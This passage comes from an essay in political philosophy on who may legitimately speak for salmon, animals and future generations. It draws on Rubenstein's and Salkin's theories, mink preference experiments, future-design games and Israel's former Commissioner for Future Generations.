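At least the first of the two derived criteria does better. Anyone can find out whether the woman from the other valley has lived below a silted dam, and if the chairman passes her over for a consultant who has never seen one, he will have to explain why. But that check relies on facts about her life and would work just as well if nobody had mentioned what future people would accept, so Dworkin's objection has some force here.

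A defender could say that the question still changes how people think. A relative who knows the patient and asks "what would he have wanted?" sometimes reaches a different answer from one who asks "what do I think is best?" Byskov and Hyams mention that the two questions might have different answers for future people too, since some of them might choose a charming liar, as some voters do now. They reply that many others would choose someone who would serve them well, and that when both kinds of candidate pass the test, we still have reason to pick the one who would serve them better. That is sensible, but it means that service to their interests decides the choice, and hypothetical acceptance has no effect in the case where it would have made a difference.

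Qualified speakers may also disagree with each other. Suppose two women each lost a house when a river flooded. One wants a proposed dam because it could hold back the water. The other expects the company that would run it to keep the reservoir full for its turbines, leaving little room for floodwater, and would rather nobody built on the flood plain again. Both know what a flood is like and worry about future residents, who might reasonably accept either woman as their speaker.

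Byskov and Hyams can say that their criterion is meant to select representatives, not policies, and that elected representatives disagree all the time. But councillors settle disagreements by voting, and the residents' votes decide how many councillors are on each side. If the panel appoints three people who agree with the first woman and one who agrees with the second, the panel has decided the numbers. Dobson's proxy election would at least take that choice away from the panel, though only environmentalists would vote. Thompson's trustee could stay out of the argument about floods and insist that whoever lives with the result be able to change it. On Eckersley's view there may be little to resolve, because both women are advocates, and the panel can hear both without naming either as the voice of the people downstream.

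## Judging speakers by their power and their duties

Evidence from either of the two flooded women may decide where people build their houses for the next century, if the panel listens to her. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, thinks that when a campaigning charity has this kind of influence, the first question should be how the charity uses it, not who authorized the charity.

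### A law about Congolese minerals

Her main example is a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. It requires companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two campaigning organisations, ENOUGH in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, wrote the clause with a colleague from the International Crisis Group. Rubenstein says they also helped choose the speakers for the regulator's public discussion about applying the clause, though ENOUGH denies involvement in that event.

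Academics and activists in both countries had warned that mining companies would leave, that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work, and that the minerals trade had little to do with the fighting. Congolese civil society groups later estimated that the clause had significantly harmed between five and twelve million people, including the miners' dependants. ENOUGH disputes the critics' account, but Rubenstein judges that the critics' predictions have largely come true.

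If accused of representing the miners badly, the two organisations can reply that they never claimed to represent the miners and were only giving an expert opinion on American legislation. Charities often make this argument. In 2012, Rubenstein searched the websites of fifteen of the largest humanitarian and development organisations and found none that claimed to represent the poor.

She thinks the reply is hard to defeat because every test of who counts as a representative has a fault. If speakers count as representatives when they claim to be, a charity can escape criticism by denying that it represents anyone. If they count when their audience believes they are, as in Rehfeld's theory, the charity has no say over the standard by which people judge it. Under a third test, a charity represents a group if it has told somebody else what the group wants or needs, but statements that pass this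 test can usually be described in other ways too. Oxfam's criticism of Ghana's health insurance scheme, for example, was also a set of factual claims and a contribution to a public debate.

Rubenstein gives two further reasons. First, charities do much besides representing people, such as briefing local organisations or pressing governments to keep election promises, and a standard for representatives does not cover this work. Second, when they do represent people, they are often second-best at it, because the people affected cannot penalize them and local organisations usually understand the place better. A second-best representative may serve democracy better by stepping back and helping someone else to speak. Oxfam Canada writes in its partnership policy that Oxfam "seeks to become redundant".

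The salmon cannot speak for themselves, so if the officer of the river charity steps back, she can only make room for a better-informed human.

### What counts as misuse

Rubenstein says influential charities hold "quasi-governmental" power, meaning they shape what coercive institutions do, directly or through public opinion. They have more of this power than a private Good Samaritan and less than a well-functioning state. She lists four ways to misuse it, roughly in order of seriousness.

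The most serious misuse of power is to damage the basic interests of poor and marginalized people. Rubenstein allows charities to leave some poor people slightly worse off, because almost any policy does. But a charity must not significantly undermine anyone's basic interests, and the expected benefits to poor and marginalized groups must outweigh the expected harms to them.

The next is displacement, which means pushing aside the people affected or their more legitimate representatives. Even if the minerals clause had helped the miners, the two organisations would still have misused their power by helping to keep Congolese critics out of the discussion. That they never claimed to represent anyone does not excuse them, because a charity that represents nobody can still shut others out. Displacement can also be unintentional. Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations jointly commissioned the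 study of Ghana's health insurance, but the World Bank kept calling it "the Oxfam report".

A charity can also misuse power by cultivating or keeping a capacity for arbitrary interference, which Rubenstein describes as the ability to significantly affect people without anyone pressing it to take their interests and preferences into account. If Congress had invited the two organisations to write the clause and they had declined only because they were busy, they would have hurt and displaced nobody but kept the power to do so next time. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, said that he and his colleagues were not very happy with either organisation but were ready to work with them because they were so influential. That influence gives people in his position a reason to flatter the organisations.

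The mildest misuse is the "lowball" offer, which leaves the weaker party better off than no deal would, but which it would have refused in fairer circumstances. For example, a rich charity might fund a poor one's research on condition that the rich one chooses the questions. Rubenstein only urges caution about such offers, since accepting one is sometimes best for the poor.

At the dam hearing, the rule about basic interests covers the salmon without requiring them to do anything. Rubenstein hopes it will also avoid the disputes over definitions that representation attracts. Some will remain for fish, because the panel still has to decide whether the interests at stake belong to the run as a whole or to each fish.

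The two milder misuses mostly concern other people at the hearing, because a salmon cannot flatter the officer or accept a poor offer from her. But if the officer's charity pays for the angler's fish counter, he may hesitate to tell the panel that her spawning figures are wrong.

Because of the rule against displacement, Rubenstein cannot drop the question of legitimacy altogether. To find that Global Witness displaced *more legitimate* representatives, we need some idea of what made them more legitimate. For the miners this is fairly easy, since Congolese organisations were closer to them and more exposed to their anger. But the salmon have not authorized the officer, the angler or the rival biologist, so whether the officer has displaced a better speaker has to depend on something else, such as knowledge or care. Rubenstein gives good reasons to look at power first, but we still have to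 decide what makes someone a legitimate representative of those who cannot speak.

### Representatives who never volunteered

Rubenstein would set aside the word "representative" when judging charities. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, keeps it and asks what people owe once others have put them in the role. She defines an informal political representative as a person or group whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on matters fit for broad public discussion, although no election or other systematic procedure selected them. Her examples include Greta Thunberg and a neighbour who complains at a council meeting on his own account and finds that the councillors have taken his complaints as the whole neighbourhood's.

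The neighbour didn't ask for this role, and Salkin (2021) thinks theories built around volunteers are incomplete because they leave out such cases. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* describes four signs that an audience has put someone in the role. The audience attributes what she says to the group, treats her as a credible source about it, relies on her word for what it wants, or invites her to stand in for it where its interests are at stake. The chairman who wrote down the officer's answers as the salmon's own showed all four.

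In Salkin's example of a mistaken audience, a student called Ambor sits in a seminar with fourteen white classmates, who turn to her for the view of Black American students even though they know she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin says the classmates are at fault for ignoring this, but that Ambor has still become a representative to them, because what she says will affect what they believe about Black Americans. Salkin calls this conscription, and it can happen to people who do not know they are in the role or do not want it.

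However, an audience makes someone a representative only if it sincerely takes them to be one. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers who did not belong to the boycott's organisation, and then announced a settlement. He had already dealt with Martin Luther King as the spokesman, and Salkin thinks he was only pretending that the ministers spoke for Black residents. His pretence did not make them representatives, but it raised the chance that newspaper readers would, by believing him. By this reasoning, a chairman who knowingly picks a compliant group to consent for the salmon does not make it their representative, though people who believe his report might.

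Salkin distinguishes two kinds of power that a representative may have. The power to influence is the capacity to shape what an audience believes about a group and what it wants, and it comes from the audience alone. Salkin holds that a representative has the power to make concessions on the group's behalf only if the group has authorized her.

A speaker without that authority can still concede a great deal in practice. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans thought it folly to agitate for social equality. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white Southerners were only too willing to answer, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." Everyone else then had to argue from Washington's offer. Likewise, the officer has no right to bind the salmon, but if she says that a fish ladder would do, anyone who later asks for a free-running river will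 sound unreasonable.

### What such a speaker owes

Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, derives a representative's duties from two duties she thinks everyone has, which are not to contribute to other people's oppression or marginalization and to work to end it. Informal representatives of oppressed groups are at particular risk of violating the first. They can greatly influence how others see the group, nobody can vote them out, and the group may have no one else to rely on, a combination that leaves the group at their mercy.

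The first principle therefore creates what Salkin calls *democracy within* duties: a representative must consult the people she represents, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. The second creates *justice without* duties, which require her to use her influence against the injustice they face. If the two conflict, the democratic duties take priority unless there is some special justification. So a spokesman who is sure that a secret deal would help the tenants should normally consult them first.

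These duties are weaker for people who did not seek the role. They vary with a representative's influence, whether she knew or should have known that she was a representative, how willing she was, and her other ties to the group. A conscripted representative has to take on the duties, or publicly disown the role, only if she has significant influence. Even then she may refuse if the audience chose her for demeaning reasons or if the duties would be unduly burdensome. The group's need for her in particular can override her refusal.

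Suppose a hydrologist comes to the dam hearing to talk about silt, and the chairman asks him what the salmon would accept. If the chairman records his answer as the salmon's, the hydrologist has become a representative without meaning to. Nobody could reasonably expect him to spend the next five years campaigning for the salmon, but he can disown the role in a single sentence, and that burden is too small to excuse him from doing so. The officer has none of these excuses, having applied for the role.

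Salkin also places duties on audiences. Before treating someone as a group's voice, an audience must have good reason to think she knows enough and must establish that she is willing. It must also conclude that the group has authorized her or would do so, and that nothing else counts decisively against treating her as its voice. Salkin admits that these conditions are difficult to meet. The chairman cannot conclude that the salmon have authorized anyone. Whether they would do so is a question of hypothetical acceptance again, applied to creatures that could never judge a speaker. Read literally, the test forbids him to treat anyone as the salmon's voice, which is roughly what Campos wanted.

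### When nobody can be consulted

Salkin developed her theory for oppressed and marginalized human groups, and all four of her democratic duties assume a group that can answer. The salmon will never answer, and the people of the next century will answer too late to guide the officer. If we count the salmon or the unborn as marginalized, the officer still has a duty to use her influence well, but in Salkin's theory the democratic duties normally limit that duty. Without them, nothing restrains an officer who is convinced she knows what justice for salmon requires.

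It would be perverse for a speaker to owe less to those more completely at her mercy. The reasons for the democratic duties still apply, so she needs other duties that serve the same purpose without requiring a reply from those she speaks for. The two theories offer some material for these duties, though none of it was written with fish in mind.

The duty to inquire has the clearest support in the texts. When nobody can tell whether a campaign has harmed people, Rubenstein considers judging the organisation by its due diligence instead. But she notes that Global Witness had published extensive research, including a survey of residents in seven mining communities, and may still have got the policy badly wrong. She also thinks research is a poor sign of care when the organisation has a reason to reach a particular conclusion whatever the evidence. The officer should therefore do more than commission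 a study from the charity's usual consultant. She should put her case to a biologist who thinks fish ladders work, and report what he says.

Requiring speakers to be candid about their doubts extends Salkin's duty of transparency, which is owed to those represented, whereas the officer can be candid only with the panel. But Salkin does object to representatives who leave an audience thinking that everyone in a group agrees, and a speaker for the next century does this if she says that "future generations" want the river to run free. The officer could speak only of needs that are safe to assume, and admit that she does not know whether a fish ladder would work on this river.

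Disclosure of interests is also an extension. Rubenstein notes that the two minerals organisations had economic and institutional incentives to believe that minerals drove the war, and she treats this as a reason to give their critics more weight. If the people deciding need that information, it seems fair to ask the speaker for it. The officer would tell the panel that her largest donor wants a hatchery and that appeals for salmon raise far more money than appeals for eels.

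Both theorists warn against shutting out rivals. Salkin says represented groups can legitimately complain of displacement, and cites the journalist George Monbiot's charge that world leaders did not invite the poor to speak because they had Bono. She points out that there is no formal limit on how many informal representatives a group can have, but an audience will listen to only so many. The rivals in her cases are usually members of the group, so extending the duty not to shut out rivals to the angler and the rival biologist goes slightly beyond her argument. The officer would have to ask the panel to call them, and give up some of her own time if the hearing is short, even though they may contradict her.

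She might wonder whether it would be better to say nothing. Salkin cites the philosopher Linda Alcoff's "The Problem of Speaking for Others" for two ways a speaker can do harm, by drawing attention to herself instead of the group and by adding to the group's oppression. Silence avoids both but does harm too. Few American legislators will question the laws that restrict where registered sex offenders may live, because voters would punish them, so almost any public argument on the offenders' behalf has to come from unelected people. Silence is worse than imperfect speech when the decision will go ahead anyway and nobody better placed is able and willing to speak. If the tenants want to address the panel, their uninvited spokesman should give way to them. The officer should give way only to someone who will speak better about the fish, because otherwise the panel will decide without hearing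 about the gravel beds.

### Her own judge

These rules leave the officer to judge for herself whether she has inquired enough, whether a doubt is worth mentioning, and whether the angler really knows the river better than she does. Careful speakers will lose time and donations by following the rules, while careless ones will ignore them. Salkin concedes that no institution enforces the duties she describes, since unelected speakers cannot be impeached, and that people have to promote those duties through social practices such as open criticism.

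Part of the answer is that other people can use a standard that they cannot enforce. They cannot see whether the officer has the salmon's interests at heart, but they can see whether she published her counts, named her donor and asked for the angler to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes seven kinds of accountability that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified in international politics. The two that suit her case are peer accountability, as when one organisation assesses the quality of the information it gets from another, and public reputation, which a charity fears losing. Neither needs the salmon's help, and both work better if she has a list of duties and others can see when she breaks one.

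This kind of check works only if critics are present. Rubenstein thinks Oxfam did little harm in Ghana, partly because Ghanaian officials and organisations contested and qualified what it said. The minerals campaigners met less resistance in Washington, where Congolese people were largely absent. A hearing about salmon is more like the Washington case, because the fish are never there to object and the panel may know little about them. If the only other person there who understands rivers works for the construction company, no one will correct the officer's errors in the company's favour.

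The objection keeps some of its force, so the sensible response is to limit what depends on the speaker's honesty. Salkin's rule about concessions sets a useful limit. A speaker need only keep her duties tolerably well to be allowed to speak, because the panel can still discount what she says and ask someone else. But a right to decide for the salmon would require their authorization, which they can never give. Public bodies might enforce some of her duties, but they could not give that authorization on the salmon's behalf.

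## Whether the interests of the voiceless can be known

The charity's officer can hardly have a duty to inquire into the salmon's interests if nobody can find out what they are. O'Neill and Vink base a speaker's authority partly on knowing the interests of those spoken for, but strict theorists doubt that anybody can know the interests of people who do not exist yet. Some writers on animals think the discussion starts from a mistake, because animals already tell people a good deal and people ignore it.

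### Are animals voiceless?

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals can be citizens. Their model is a person with a severe cognitive disability, who may never put her wishes into words. A carer who has known her for years can still learn from her gestures and refusals what she enjoys and whom she trusts, and can help her act on it. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this dependent agency, and they find it in dogs, cows and other animals that live with people. A cow that balks at the door of a milking shed, for example, is showing the farmer that she doesn't want to go in. On this view, he should be finding out what she wants, and calling her "voiceless" is an excuse not to try.

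Eva Meijer takes the argument further in *When Animals Speak* (2019). She thinks language includes much more than human words, and that people and animals already exchange meanings through movement, sound and habit. One of her cases is the wild geese around Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, which the authorities kill because geese can endanger aircraft. The geese learn where they are in danger and move, and people then change their methods. Meijer treats this as a political relationship that people conduct badly, and she wants institutions in which the animals' responses count. (Interspecies councils, where people take the parts of other species, grow out of similar ideas.)

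Animals can express more about their own lives than about who should speak for them. If a woman tells her friends that her dog loves the car, but the dog shakes and drools whenever she opens the car door, its behaviour contradicts her as plainly as words could. That behaviour doesn't show whether she is the right person to speak for dogs when the council debates kennels. Because animals can show this much about their own lives, people who speak for them have less excuse for not looking at what they do.

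Donaldson and Kymlicka's carer also knows one individual very well, and nobody knows a salmon that well. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat wild animals as members of sovereign communities, which show mostly by avoiding people that they want to be left alone. This is some help at the dam hearing, but the panel cannot learn from it whether a fish ladder would be good enough. The doubt is deeper for insects, because although a bee's choices between flowers are behaviour we can interpret, people disagree about whether anything matters to the bee.

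A river has no behaviour in this sense. If engineers straighten it and it floods the next town, a hydrologist can learn about the channel from the flood without treating it as a response from the river.

Designers have tried to find out what nonhumans need, but their methods are limited. *Understanding the Needs of Nonhuman Stakeholders in Design Process* (Yanlıç and Coşkun, 2024) reviews thirty papers and finds that most methods deal with animals or manufactured objects, and few with plants, microbes, soil or water. One designer filmed moss through a microscope and added six human voices to advocate for it. Even if software could decode animal signals, it would not help with moss. Others write "personas", profiles of an imaginary frog or chicken with its own wants and fears, based on interviews with biologists or farmers. Designers who use personas warn that they still reflect a human mindset,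 and that people can misuse them to justify what they had already decided.

### What a mink will pay to swim

For animals that can move about and choose, researchers have a better method than imagining what the animals want. In a choice test, they let an animal move freely between two options and record where it spends its time. The results can contradict people's assumptions. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals advised against flooring hens' cages with fine hexagonal wire, which it thought uncomfortable. When researchers later let hens choose, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

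A choice test only ranks the options on offer. The hens may have disliked both floors, or hardly cared. Consumer-demand tests therefore make each option harder to reach, usually by requiring more physical effort, and measure how much less the animal uses it. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *To swim or not to swim*, compare this with human shopping. People go on buying bread or rice at almost any price, so economists call demand for them inelastic, whereas people give up luxuries such as cars when the price rises. In animal tests, researchers measure elasticity as the slope of a graph of the logarithm of the number of visits against the logarithm of the effort required. If doubling the effort halves the visits, the slope is −1. If the animal keeps coming almost as often, the slope is close to zero and demand is inelastic.

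Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, used this method on a question that campaigners and fur farmers disputed. Farms then produced about 30 million mink pelts a year and kept the animals in wire cages roughly 90 centimetres long, 40 wide and 30 high, with a nest box. Opponents said that the mink must be frustrated, since wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and dive for prey. Defenders replied that farmed mink had adapted to captivity, since they were healthy and bred well.

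The researchers housed eight male and eight female mink singly, each in an ordinary farm cage with access to seven extra compartments. One led to a pool 1.5 metres long, half a metre wide and 20 centimetres deep. Five others offered a second nest site made of hay, a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones, that changed every day. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would work for extra space alone.

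To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a one-way door. The researchers changed the load on the doors each week for six weeks, from zero to 1.25 kilograms. (Vinke and colleagues give the top weight as 1.12 kilograms.) The mink lived in the apparatus day and night and could not swim anywhere else, so they had to push through a door each time they wanted to swim.

Mason and her colleagues then calculated four measures of value:

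- Total expenditure, the amount of work a mink did to reach a compartment over the whole experiment.
- Reservation price, the heaviest door it was willing to push.
- Consumer surplus, the area under the demand curve, which economists use to estimate what something is worth to a buyer.
- Elasticity, how sharply visits fell as the doors got heavier.

The pool ranked first for the mink on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that they pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice.

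The researchers also denied fourteen of the mink access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by about 34% without the pool. It did not rise when the mink lost access to the hay nest or the empty compartment. The two increases did not differ significantly, but with fourteen animals that is weak evidence that losing the pool was as bad as going hungry.

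In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, published in *Nature*, Mason and colleagues concluded that caging mink probably frustrates them, mainly by preventing them from swimming. The mink they studied had grown up on farms and came from stock bred in captivity for over seventy generations.

### What the mink's choice leaves open

Seven years later, Vinke and colleagues reviewed the research on mink and water. Jonathan Cooper, who had helped run the experiment, co-wrote the review, which is much more cautious. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with a bath never entered it. In another, mink worked for a running wheel much as they did for water. Most studies found that a bath did not reduce stereotypies, the repetitive movements that often indicate poor welfare in caged animals.

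The stress result is also less certain than it first seemed. When Mason and another colleague later shut mink out of a bath, the animals scrabbled to get back in, but their hormone levels did not change significantly. The review suggests that cortisol may have risen in the original experiment for other reasons. Mink like to drink from the bath, so those without it may have been thirsty, and a blocked door may be stressful whatever is behind it.

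Vinke and colleagues think that swimming is probably not an innate need in mink. They suggest that the pool creates the wish to use it, so a mink that has never swum may not miss it. That may not justify fur farmers in withholding pools, because an animal's welfare presumably includes what it enjoys as well as what it misses. Few people would accept that a child who has never been outdoors is doing fine because she does not ask to go. The same review reports that young mink with access to water played more, which may be a sign that they enjoy it.

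The experiment shows what these mink wanted, in that apparatus, once they knew what was on offer. Drawing conclusions about their welfare takes further steps, because an animal can want something that harms it, as Vink's dogs did when they pulled towards a park full of disease, and can lack something it has never learned to want. People who speak for mink also have to decide how to represent the minority that never got wet, which the usual practice of reporting averages would leave out.

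Moving from knowledge of animals' welfare to policy is harder still. Over 1.5 million Europeans signed a petition to ban fur farming. At the European Commission's request, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, by the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), assessed whether farms could prevent or substantially reduce the main welfare problems. According to Fur Free Alliance's *EU fur farms fail animal welfare* (2025), a campaigners' account, EFSA concluded that they could not do so in the present cages. Yet The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026) reports that the Commission still prefers welfare rules for each species to a ban, citing the economic effects on regions that still produce fur.

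Mink farming in the EU is ending because of a ban meant to protect other wildlife from mink, rather than because of evidence about what mink want. UA.News' *Denmark to end mink breeding by August 2029* (2026) explains that the EU added mink to its list of invasive species in 2025, which prohibits keeping them. Denmark, once the world's largest producer, considered asking for an exemption but decided against it, and its minister said that the government had chosen animal welfare. Evidence about what mink want may have helped him make that claim.

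### Misrepresenting future people and neglecting them

Researchers cannot test the preferences of people who will be born in ninety years. Those people will almost certainly have the needs that Zwarthoed thinks safe to assume, such as clean water and food, and they will probably need good health and a stable climate too. Whether they will want wild salmon, cheap electricity or a particular landscape depends on tastes and circumstances that nobody can predict. An engineer speaking for future generations in the 1920s might sincerely have promised that they would be grateful for every dam, but Americans have since paid to remove some of those dams.

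A useful check on a claim about future people is whether it would still be true if their values turned out very different from ours. If the silt behind the dam contains lead, it will harm them whatever they value. Even if they are quite likely to mourn the salmon, that depends on their values.

Setälä distinguishes two ways decision-makers can fail future people. They *misrepresent* future people when they get their interests wrong through ignorance, bias or opportunism. They *neglect* them when they lack the motivation to give those interests proper consideration.

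Decisions tend to fail future people's basic needs and their preferences in different ways. Nobody at a hearing on a dam will deny that people in a hundred years will need safe water. If the panel approves a dam that leaves them with poisoned silt, it has probably neglected that need because it preferred cheap power now, and better information about future people would do little to prevent this. When a speaker tells the panel that future generations will want the valley wild, or industrial, the greater danger is misrepresentation, because she may be describing her own wishes.

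Setälä notes that neglect can look like misrepresentation. If the company's forecast leaves out the cost of removing the dam, the panel will have a false picture of what later residents need, perhaps because nobody took the trouble to commission a better forecast. She thinks discussion among varied, well-informed citizens is a good remedy for misrepresentation, since they can correct one another's errors. She is less hopeful that it can remedy neglect, because future people appear in such discussions only as abstractions or statistics, which rarely move anyone. If the participants share an interest in cheap power, they may also reinforce that interest in one another.

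### Asking people to speak as the future

Since 2014, researchers have tested a remedy in which someone in a discussion is assigned to speak for future generations. Economists in Japan call such people "imaginary future generations". In their first experiment, students at Kochi University of Technology played a game in groups of three, with each group standing for one generation in a chain of five. Each group chose between two sums to share, which started at 3,600 and 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger sum, both sums offered to the next group fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller, they stayed the same.

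*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with twelve chains of successive groups. In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card telling them to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, though this person's pay still came out of the present group's money. The groups had ten minutes to talk. Of the 35 groups with such a member, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28%).

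In groups with a spokesperson for the future, 54% of the other members also ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in the ordinary groups. About three in ten of the spokespeople still favoured the larger sum in the end.

All the players had seen the full table of payoffs and knew that the later groups' interest was simply to have more yen, so the result cannot have come from spokespeople telling the others what future people want. The experiment left out the hard part of speaking for people in the next century, which is finding out what they need. The card may have made people care more, or made it respectable to argue against taking the money. The researchers suspected that students taking instructions from professors might have felt bound to play the part well. They also pointed out that the players could see the next group in the waiting room, whereas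 a dam panel cannot see the future generations its decision will affect.

Another result supports this. Among groups whose three members were all inclined to share with others, about half chose the sustainable option with or without a spokesperson. The spokesperson made a difference in groups with less generous members, where one could add more concern.

Later work varies the method. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a one-player version, in which players imagined belonging to the next generation, made a request to the present one, and then returned to the present to choose. According to Kuo and colleagues, these players were 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Kuo's team collected 950 valid responses to an online survey in Taiwan at the end of 2021. A randomly selected half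 of the respondents answered questions that prompted them to imagine future generations and then took on the role. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. But respondents only stated a preference, and they received a gift voucher whichever scheme they picked.

Other attempts have been less successful. Kuo and colleagues report that the method had a significant effect in rural Bangladesh but little in the cities, and that in another study it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried letters instead of role-play. They randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both letters increased empathic concern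 for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

The two results do not contradict each other, because the parents were reading, whereas the students in Kochi had to argue a case face to face with people who would share the money. Perhaps the effect depends on having someone in the room who will object. Still, the letters show that more concern does not always change people's choices.

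Concern also depends on who the future people are. In two preregistered studies with over 3,000 participants, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* used the same kind of game and varied who the later players were. People chose the sustainable option more often when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and the selfish option more often when they would go to outsiders. This held for arbitrary groups and for Japan and China. Participants felt more responsible for their own side's descendants. If the dam would mostly harm people across a border, a local volunteer who plays "the future" may well be thinking of her own valley's future.

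Saijo, who originated the method, describes its aim in *Future design* (2025) as activating people's ability to prioritise the happiness of future generations. The method is therefore meant to correct neglect, and the points above do not count against it on those terms. But there is little reason to expect people in the role to know more, and some reason to expect them to imagine the future as an extension of the present. When the United Nations University asked young participants to picture life in 2050, they typically came up with technological advances such as flying cars, and its researchers found that older people often did better. Setälä therefore wants such role-play to take place within a wider discussion that includes forecasts and experts, where others can correct the players' picture of the future.

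Researchers could test whether speaking as future residents helps people know what those residents will want. They might ask one group to speak as the valley's residents ten years from now and another to forecast those residents' wishes, seal both sets of answers, and survey the actual residents ten years later. If the role-players came closer, that would be a reason to trust their knowledge as well as their motivation. This would be a start, though a decade is short compared with the life of a dam.

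### Two speakers for the same fish

Opposing speakers can each claim to know what the same animals need, as fur farmers and their critics did with mink. The experiment with the doors settled part of that dispute, so farmers could no longer cite good health and large litters as proof that their mink wanted nothing more. Conservationists and animal-rights advocates have a harder dispute over whether to kill some animals for the good of their species.

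Suppose a parasite that kills young salmon gets into the river. The fisheries agency proposes to poison the lower reaches, which would kill the parasite and every fish there, and then restock the river with eggs saved from the same run. Norway has done this in many rivers. The charity's officer supports the plan and says the salmon need it. An animal-rights campaigner opposes it and says no salmon wants to suffocate.

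Evidence could change either speaker's position considerably. If some of the young fish resist the parasite, the run may recover by itself, and the officer would lose her main reason for using the poison. If the parasite would slowly kill most of the young fish every year, while a single use of the poison would kill quickly, someone who counts only the suffering of individual fish has a reason to accept the poison. It also matters how long the poisoned fish take to die, how much they feel, and whether a barrier or a milder chemical would work instead. Biologists can investigate all of these questions. The panel should ask both speakers beforehand which answers would change their minds, because a speaker who cannot name any is probably not relying on facts about fish.

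But suppose the biologists report that without the poison the adults now in the river will live out their lives normally, but the run will die out within twenty years. The campaigner may then say that the plan would kill thousands of living fish for the sake of fish that do not exist, and the officer may say that without the plan a wild run will vanish forever. They now agree about what would happen but disagree about whether the client is the run or each fish in it. A choice test cannot help, because a salmon cannot choose between its own life and the survival of its run.

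Agreement between speakers can hide a difference in whose interests they are defending. Humane World for Animals' *Denmark pulls the plug on mink farming* welcomes the Danish decision for the sake of the mink, while a conservationist might welcome it for the sake of the birds and voles that escaped mink eat. The two may disagree about a later proposal to trap the mink already living wild along the riverbanks.

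## Who can check a spokesperson, and how much power one should have

A biologist can show that a speaker is wrong about silt or parasites, but salmon and unborn people cannot act on the error, so someone else must be able to. Strict theorists conclude that such a speaker is uncontrolled, while their opponents think other people can do enough of the checking. Since 2001 several countries have created public offices to speak for future people or for nature. The rules of these offices, and what happened to them, show who checked them in practice and for what.

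### Israel's commissioner and the power to delay

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law that created a Commissioner for Future Generations and made it hard for politicians to appoint an ally. According to the English translation in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), a committee of three Knesset members and three academics recommends at least two candidates, and the Speaker appoints one of them with another committee's approval. Candidates must have stayed out of party politics for two years. In Rehfeld's terms the selection agent was partly independent, though the Speaker and half the committee belonged to the Knesset, which the commissioner was supposed to restrain.

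Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to hold the post. Committee chairmen had to invite him whenever he declared that a bill mattered to future generations, and the Knesset attached a summary of his opinion to the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries.

His most important power came from a clause that gave him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a survey of such offices, treats this as a suspensive veto, because he could hold up budget legislation that had to pass quickly. But the Knesset's Hebrew text of the law (2001) lets the committee's chairman decide how much time is reasonable, so the chairman could probably have set a deadline.

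Shoham rarely used his power to delay bills, and he did so behind the scenes. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his view that a commissioner who delayed bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". According to Rose and Hoffmann, he once informally threatened government representatives with the power to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools, and the law passed quickly. Its most direct beneficiaries were already alive, but others had asked Shoham to speak for living children as well as unborn people, and he had agreed, which partly eased the apparent conflict between generations.

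Like Thompson's trustee, he aimed to leave future people as many choices as possible, without claiming to know what they would want. He opposed decisions that would severely narrow those choices. Even so, his role spread to the coastline, pensions, childhood obesity and preventive medicine. His office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. Some of those might have passed without him, but this is a respectable record for an office with at most four staff.

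When the term of Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations ended in 2006, the law required a successor, but nobody appointed one, and the Knesset abolished the office in 2010. Members complained about its cost and said that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Cost is a weak explanation, since the budget was about €400,000 a year. One member objected that the commission had failed to separate "providing facts and a spectrum of positions" from deciding what was morally good. A strict theorist would make much the same complaint, since the elected member was saying that an unelected commissioner could only be an advocate.

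The Speaker could dismiss a commissioner only for unfitting conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction, and only after a hearing. These safeguards protected Shoham, but they did not stop parliament from leaving the post vacant. Five Knesset members proposed a new commission in the Future Generations Commission Bill (2021), which defined future generations as people not yet born who will one day belong to the state's population.

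### Hungary's commissioner and his complainants

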